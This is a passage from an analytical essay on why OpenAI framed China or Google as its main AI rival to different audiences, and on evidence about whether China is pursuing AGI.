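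Differences in audience explain more. In 2017, Altman reportedly described a Chinese crash programme to intelligence officials, while his co-founders were writing to each other about Hassabis. He also seems to adapt his message to individual listeners. Shortly before Trump's inauguration, Altman told him in a 25-minute call that the industry would reach AGI during Trump's term, according to three people cited in an article that ran in The Japan Times (2025). The article describes this as an appeal to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal.

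OpenAI tends to name whichever rival its reader can do something about, and this explains its choices better than whether the reader is in Washington. OpenAI's message varied even within Washington. In May 2023, Altman mostly asked the Senate for rules that would bind OpenAI. Turley testified for the Justice Department, and the newsletter attacking Google was written for readers in the capital. Judge Mehta could make Google hand over search data but had no power over DeepSeek, while the White House could approve power lines and had reason to care about China. Most people who lobby tailor their arguments this way, and it doesn't require them to believe anything false.

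OpenAI's need for favours and infrastructure also explains the timing of its warnings. The reported 2017 claim came with a request for billions of dollars. OpenAI then got its money from Microsoft and other private investors, and for several years its public documents rarely mentioned China. The warnings returned in 2024, when OpenAI wanted Washington's help with its data centres. That October, when OpenAI commented on national security work and asked for comparatively little, it named no rival. Its softer tone in 2026 also fits this explanation, because by then export controls and bans on models could hurt its business.

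This explanation is weak because it's difficult to refute. Almost any policy submission asks for something, so a warning about China will nearly always accompany a request. Better evidence would be a case where OpenAI made the China argument against its own interests. Lehane did propose that China have no access to American AI, which would mean giving up a very large market, but OpenAI had never officially offered its services there, so the sacrifice was small.

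Some evidence fits the idea that OpenAI stopped attacking Google because it had overtaken Google. Once OpenAI was ahead, any argument that the frontrunner in AI is dangerous would have applied to OpenAI itself. Turley's 2024 document shows that people at the company thought of themselves as leaders. Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2024 OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion and was struggling to find enough computing power for all its new users.

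But OpenAI campaigned against Google in April, August and September 2025, before Gemini 3 put Google ahead. It could do so because Google still led in search, browsers and phones. When Google later pulled ahead in AI, the old warning about control of AGI didn't return, at least in the published parts of Altman's memos. OpenAI's lead also can't explain the reported 2017 claim, since OpenAI was then a small lab that expected to lose, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI would replace Google with China. At most, it helps explain why OpenAI stopped making one argument about Google.

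OpenAI needed government help, and it tended to name the rival that its reader could act against. Together, these two facts explain more of the dates than anything else. China's progress probably explains the sharper tone of early 2025. These explanations are compatible, because a person who sincerely feared China would also want more power stations and would make the argument about China to the officials who could approve them.

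### Is China racing to AGI?

The threat explanation also depends on what China is trying to do. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that China's top leaders haven't made AGI a national target and that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt it is close. The government mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices, to help the economy depend less on cheap exports. It has spent on computing power and data for that purpose, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a big state investment in a Manhattan Project-style effort to build AGI. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use China to justify it.

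The main national policy, the "AI+" plan of August 2025, supports them. It sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, and Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* describes it as deliberately playing down excitement about the frontier. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. It quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promising that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer answers that Ding was only trying not to frighten the Americans. One could dismiss any calm official statement that way, so the dispute has to be judged on what China funds and builds.

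The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from autumn 2025, makes the most detailed opposing case, that China is pursuing AGI as well as wide adoption. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020. The city published measures in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai started an AGI programme in April 2025. Xi told the Politburo that month to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was a certainty and that the final goal was superintelligence. On this view, China can pursue both wide adoption and frontier research because each supports the other.

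Jamestown shows convincingly that Chinese officials take AGI seriously and that local governments pay for work on it, but it is less convincing about national policy. The passages it quotes from Xi's 2025 speech and the AI+ plan don't use the Chinese term for AGI. The plan refers to AI agents and foundation models, which Jamestown calls "AGI-adjacent". An industry ministry's order to build "general large models" is also weak evidence, since a general model can just mean something like ChatGPT. But Jamestown slightly understates its case when it says that national policy in 2017 and 2018 avoided the term, because the passage it quotes from the 2017 plan includes it in a list of research topics.

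Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society and that America's focus on language models distracts it from useful applications, but they write that China "has by no means de-emphasized" AGI.

By 2026 the best evidence for a race was the investment in Chinese labs and the quality of their models. State-backed institutions invested in DeepSeek after Liang had told investors repeatedly that he was committed to AGI, so they very likely knew they were funding work on AGI rather than factory software. Kimi K3 showed that a Chinese lab could come close to the frontier. In June an Alibaba Cloud manager said China was only "100 days behind" in frontier models, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. But he also said that China's greatest advantages were in applications.

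Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, written in 2026, counts Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that mostly competes on efficiency, adoption and robots. American chip controls partly explain this, since a lab that can't buy enough chips will work on efficiency whether or not it wants AGI. That complicates the argument that China isn't racing. But when Washington relaxed its controls on one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government that thought AGI was a few years away, and that the first country to build it would win, would probably have bought every chip it could. Beijing may be preparing for a longer contest in which it needs its own chips, but that would still be different from the sprint American companies describe.

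Some of OpenAI's claims are therefore better supported than others. Xi's speech supports Altman's claim in the op-ed that authoritarian governments would spend heavily to catch up in AI. Lehane put AGI and China's 2030 target in the same sentence, as if the target were for AGI, which is much more doubtful. The reported claim of a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project in 2017 has the least support. Even in Jamestown's account, the 2017 national plan included AGI only as a research topic, and the first AGI institute opened three years later.

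China could still become dangerous without racing to AGI. A government that wanted AI mainly for its factories would need many of the same models, engineers and data centres, and it could also use them for surveillance or cyberattacks. That risk would justify guarding model weights and keeping some chips out of China. It is a weaker reason to hurry, because hurrying helps most if whoever reaches AGI first keeps the advantage.

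### What the documents can't show about motive

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Altman chose China as the subject of his July 2024 op-ed. Musk's lawsuit made public messages that show the founders' reasoning in 2017, but no similar messages about the op-ed have come out. The public has seen only a few quoted sentences from the late 2025 memos, and Altman might have discussed China in the rest.

Page Hedley, the former policy adviser, opposed the plan to make governments bid for AGI. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* quotes him as saying that the risk of staff leaving "was always something that had more weight in Sam's calculations" than the risk of a war between great powers. Hedley was there and knew Altman, but he is inferring a motive from Altman's conduct.

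The timing of Altman's request for data centres doesn't show whether he believed the argument about China either. If he became convinced in early 2024 that China might win, he would have written an op-ed asking for data centres. He might have written the same op-ed if he wanted data centres and was looking for an argument that Washington would accept. He might also have started using the argument because it worked and come to believe it after repeating it for a year, in which case even he might not be able to say whether he used it or believed it first.

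Some records could narrow this down. An internal assessment of Chinese labs from before July 2024 would show whether OpenAI's leaders were worried about them when they had no official to persuade. Drafts of the op-ed might show whether the list of requests was written before the warning about China. A record of what Altman told his staff about DeepSeek in January 2025 would also help.
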